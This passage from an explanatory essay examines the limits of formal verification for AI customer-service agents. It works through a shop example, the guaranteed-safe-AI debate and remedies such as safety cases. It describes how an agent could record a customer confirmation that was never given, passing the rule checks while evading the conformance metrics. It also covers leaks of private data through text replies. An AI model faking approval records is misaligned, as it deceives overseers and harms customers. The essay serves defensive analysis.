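| The money goes to the original payment method | card_1 and card_1 | pass |
| The customer has confirmed this action on this order | step 3 names "refund" and W1 | pass |

The shop now expects Mia to send back a lamp she wanted to keep, and she has no refund for the broken one. A benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one would count this run as a failure. The run still conforms perfectly to the specification, because Mia's request appears only in the chat and no rule refers to the chat.

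### Agent-C's confirmation tool

Step 3 is modelled on `action_confirmed`, a tool that Kamath and colleagues added so that the customer's "yes" would appear in the trace. The tool has no other effect. It takes an action name and an order ID. The printed rule for cancellations requires an earlier `action_confirmed` call with the matching name and ID.

Nothing in the published design stops the agent from recording an approval that the customer never gave. The model controls when the tool is called, neither of its arguments refers to a message, and none of the listed database lookups reads the conversation. A false confirmation would therefore satisfy the rule. This is an inference from the design. Kamath and colleagues do not discuss the possibility or report a case of it.

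The enforcement might even encourage false confirmations, though this is also an inference. When Agent-C rejects a cancellation because the trace contains no confirmation, the agent can ask the customer and record the answer, or it can record a confirmation without asking. Both can satisfy the constraint, and the second takes fewer steps.

Neither of the paper's main measures, utility and conformance, would reveal that an agent had recorded a confirmation the customer never gave. If the agent records one without asking and cancels the right order, the database is still correct and the trace still conforms. Comparing the recorded confirmations with the chat logs would show how often this happened, but the paper reports no such comparison. Its 100% conformance figures show that the agent recorded the required confirmations, but not whether customers gave them.

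Even an honest confirmation covers less than the policy requires. Before a return, the customer must confirm the order, the items and the payment method. If the rule for returns has the same form as the one for cancellations, the solver would treat a customer's agreement to return one lamp as agreement to return everything in the order.

### Faulty rules and weak policies

People, like language models, can make mistakes when translating requirements into formal rules. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) encoded three published medical guidelines, then tested versions with realistic transcription errors. One guideline calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy if blood pressure stays at or above 160 systolic or 110 diastolic. If "or" is mistakenly written as "and", the rules leave a patient with a reading of 170/100 untreated. Another encoding omits a blood-count criterion, and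 its rules send home a 22-day-old infant with a fever and a warning sign of serious infection.

The SMT solver Z3 found these errors because the researchers had stated the safety property separately and correctly. If the property had contained the same mistaken "and", Z3 would have proved the faulty rules safe.

A specification does not rule out a harm that the policy itself permits. Under τ-bench's retail policy, customers authenticate with an email address, or a name and postcode. Suppose Mia's former flatmate, who knows her email address, contacts the shop and asks where "her" next parcel is going. The agent authenticates the flatmate as Mia, reads the order and gives out Mia's new address. The flatmate can then have the parcel redirected, because the policy allows address changes on pending orders once the customer confirms them. The agent has followed the policy exactly, and every event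 in the trace is accurate.

Agent-C's adversarial tests could not have counted it as harm when a customer gives someone else's correct details, because their definition of harm requires a policy violation. None of the retail task descriptions mentions such a customer.

### Messages, lookups and changing conditions

Mediation fails whenever the agent can cause harm without a tool call. In Agent-C, the solver checks whether the run may end with a text reply, but not what the reply says. If an order record contains a note with the courier's private phone number, the agent could disclose the number in its reply to Mia without breaking any rule. It could also wrongly promise that the shop pays for return postage.

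The state that a check relies on can be wrong because a record changes between the lookup and the call, as when the warehouse ships a parcel just before its cancellation. A record can also be wrong from the start. In two of Kamath and colleagues' adversarial tasks, a customer wants to cancel a delivered order and insists that it never arrived. The agent should refuse, because the benchmark's database is correct by definition. In a real shop, some parcels marked "delivered" never arrive, and the same check would refuse an honest customer. It would also let the agent arrange the return of goods the customer doesn't have.

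*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem of stability with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention. Its failure rate in similar conditions is probably very low. (With 95% confidence, the rate is below about three per million miles.) But human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them, and the estimate may then no longer hold. In the shop, fraudsters could learn which requests a guard lets through. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI itself creates unprecedented situations.

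### Bugs in verified systems

The same problem occurs in conventional software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems for coordinating several computers whose implementations have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing. Some crashed servers, some returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the verification guarantees. The bugs arose because assumptions that the verified parts relied on did not hold.

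MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists where such assumptions arise. A verified program still depends on an unverified operating system, for instance to send messages. Engineers can also misuse the verification tools, and a specification can guarantee too little or too much. One question in the notes is whether a specification guarantees that a request takes effect at most once.

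Suppose the shop's payment provider refunds Mia, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the agent. The trace records an error, and the agent tries again. The rule allows one successful refund per order, and the trace contains none, so the second call is permitted and Mia gets her money twice. The solver applied the rule correctly, but the trace had recorded a successful refund as an error.

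The checker itself can also have bugs. During development, the verifier in *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* reported solver timeouts as "the property holds" until the researchers' own tests revealed the error. Agent-C does not treat a timeout as a pass, but its theorems cover only the published algorithms, not the program that implements them.

The count of sixteen bugs in three systems doesn't show how many bugs the proofs prevented, so it is not an argument against verification. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, which sells software testing, considers systems built on Raft, a method by which several computers agree on a shared record. It expects that building such a system without a formal specification would lead to many orders of magnitude more bugs. It gives no measurement for this, though the claim runs against its commercial interest. It also notes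 that formal specifications are rarely complete and that working code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions.

### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to make more of these assumptions part of the mathematics. In their position paper, a "guaranteed safe" AI system has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
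- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, through a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen.

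Agent-C has a specification and a verifier, but in place of a world model it has little more than database lookups. A guaranteed safe version for the shop would also have to model lost parcels, impostors and dropped connections. Its specification could then set requirements on outcomes, for example that at most one conversation in 100,000 ends with a payment to the wrong person.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in safety. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also cite bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison assumes that engineers can model an AI agent's surroundings roughly as well as the load on a bridge,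 which critics doubt.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it would be better to analyse the threats directly. Andrew Dickson argues in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees.

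Dickson also says that most advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. In a reply, Martinez Suñe points out that the position paper allows the specification to include probabilities of harm, so the aim is to keep risk within a known limit rather than eliminate it.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, answers the point about accuracy in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can be correct without being exact, as when it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Ammann suggests that one could show that a virus can't infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

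A modeller can always make a model safer to rely on by allowing for more outcomes, but the verifier may then approve almost nothing, which is the main difficulty with cautious models. A shop that treats every customer as a possible impostor will never give an address to the wrong person, but it also can't tell Mia where her parcel is going. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that it is feasible to build models both cautious enough to be sound and precise enough to be useful.

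Ammann also plans to monitor the system during operation. Hatfield-Dodds calls this an excellent idea, but argues that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This argument against the guarantee is weaker, because the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. The monitor is meant to detect when reality departs from that model, so that a more cautious backup system can take over.

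The two sides are closer on where the method could work. Ammann thinks it best suits well-understood domains, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be specified formally. Ammann also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over large numbers. On this view, the shop could perhaps get a guarantee about its agent's refunds, but not about what the agent writes to Mia. It might also bound the average rate of fraud, as long as fraudsters don't adapt to the guard. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates point to closed domains when arguing that the method is feasible, but to the dangers of AI in general when arguing that it is important.

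A dispute about DNA synthesis machines shows why the choice of specification matters. Hatfield-Dodds understood an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to require a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for humans, which would be far beyond present biology. Omohundro replied that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly verify such a machine, but the proof would cover only the comparison with the list. The coverage assumption, here the judgement about harm, would remain with the board.

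A research programme meant to demonstrate the approach has since changed course. In April 2025, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, 2025) described a £59 million effort to build a "gatekeeper" with a formal world model and safety specifications, which would produce AI agents with quantitative guarantees for managing physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the programme also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such gatekeepers.

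In November 2025, ARIA abandoned the part of the programme that was to develop this general method, citing the unexpectedly fast progress of frontier AI (ARIA, 2025). In 2026, it also shifted the programme's applications towards cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems those computers control, because AI writes software much faster than anyone can check it.

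The change leaves critics largely without the convincing demonstration they demanded, but it doesn't show that good world models are impossible, since ARIA gave a different reason for the change. Formal methods are also less contested in cybersecurity, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified software.

### Remedies

The most direct way to address the record assumption is to stop relying on the model to record the customer's confirmation. When the agent proposes a refund, the chat program could show the customer the order, items and destination, copied from the proposed call, with a button to approve them. Pressing the button would write the confirmation to the trace, and the rule would require the refund's arguments to match it. Mia would see that the agent was about to refund the wrong lamp. The method adds a step for every customer, and some will press the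 button without reading the details. It also doesn't stop the flatmate, who would approve the new address.

The shop can achieve complete mediation of tool calls if the agent has no passwords or connections of its own and can reach the shop's data only through the checked tools. Text replies are harder to check because no simple rule separates a helpful answer from a harmful one. The shop can reduce the risk by limiting what the model reads. For example, if the tool removes the courier's phone number from the order record, the agent can't repeat it. A second model could screen the replies, but this would not prove that they are safe.

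Tests can find faults in a specification before the agent runs. MIT's lecture notes recommend testing specifications and fuzzing the interfaces between verified and unverified parts, which means sending those interfaces many random or malformed inputs. Random tests of the rules themselves can miss rare combinations. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* compared several methods on 832 small, synthetic sets of medical rules, 612 of which violated a stated safety property.

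| Method | Violations found | Time per rule set |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 612 of 612 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 of 612 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 of 612 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 of 612 | 0.004 seconds |

The random tests found only 36% of the violations at the greatest depth, where a fault appears only when twelve elements combine or occur in sequence. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the rule sets and, by majority vote, found 16 of 20 violations, but only one of the four deepest. Expert review is therefore a weak safeguard against errors that arise from interactions between rules. GPT-5.5 did as well as the solver here, but its verdicts don't include a proof that no violation remains.

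All of these methods need a property to test against. The shop would have to list, without looking at its existing rules, the outcomes it wants to exclude, such as a refund for an order the customer didn't mention. A solver could then search for traces that satisfy every rule but still lead to such an outcome. In the lamp example, this would show that the rules have no link to the customer's request.

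Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers of high-risk systems to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. The evidence can combine proofs and tests. For the shop's agent, a safety case could go through the assumptions one by one:

| Assumption | Evidence in advance | Sign of failure in use |
|---|---|---|
| Record | the chat program writes confirmations, and the payment provider's records confirm refunds | a refund in the provider's records that is missing from the trace |
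| Mediation | the agent has no access to data except through checked tools | a database change without a matching call |
| State | the lookup and the call share one transaction | customers report that "delivered" parcels never arrived |
| Translation | a solver finds no conforming trace that breaks the separately written properties | a reviewer finds a permitted call that the policy forbids |
| Coverage | people outside the project list harms that the policy would permit | fraud or privacy complaints after conforming runs |
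| Stability | the data are recent and come from the same kind of customer | observed rates drift away from the predicted ones |

A safety case doesn't make any of these assumptions true, but it gives the shop a reason to look for the signs in the last column. This matters most for coverage, because when the flatmate obtains Mia's address, the monitor, the solver and the conformance rate all show nothing unusual. The shop will probably learn of the harm only if Mia complains.
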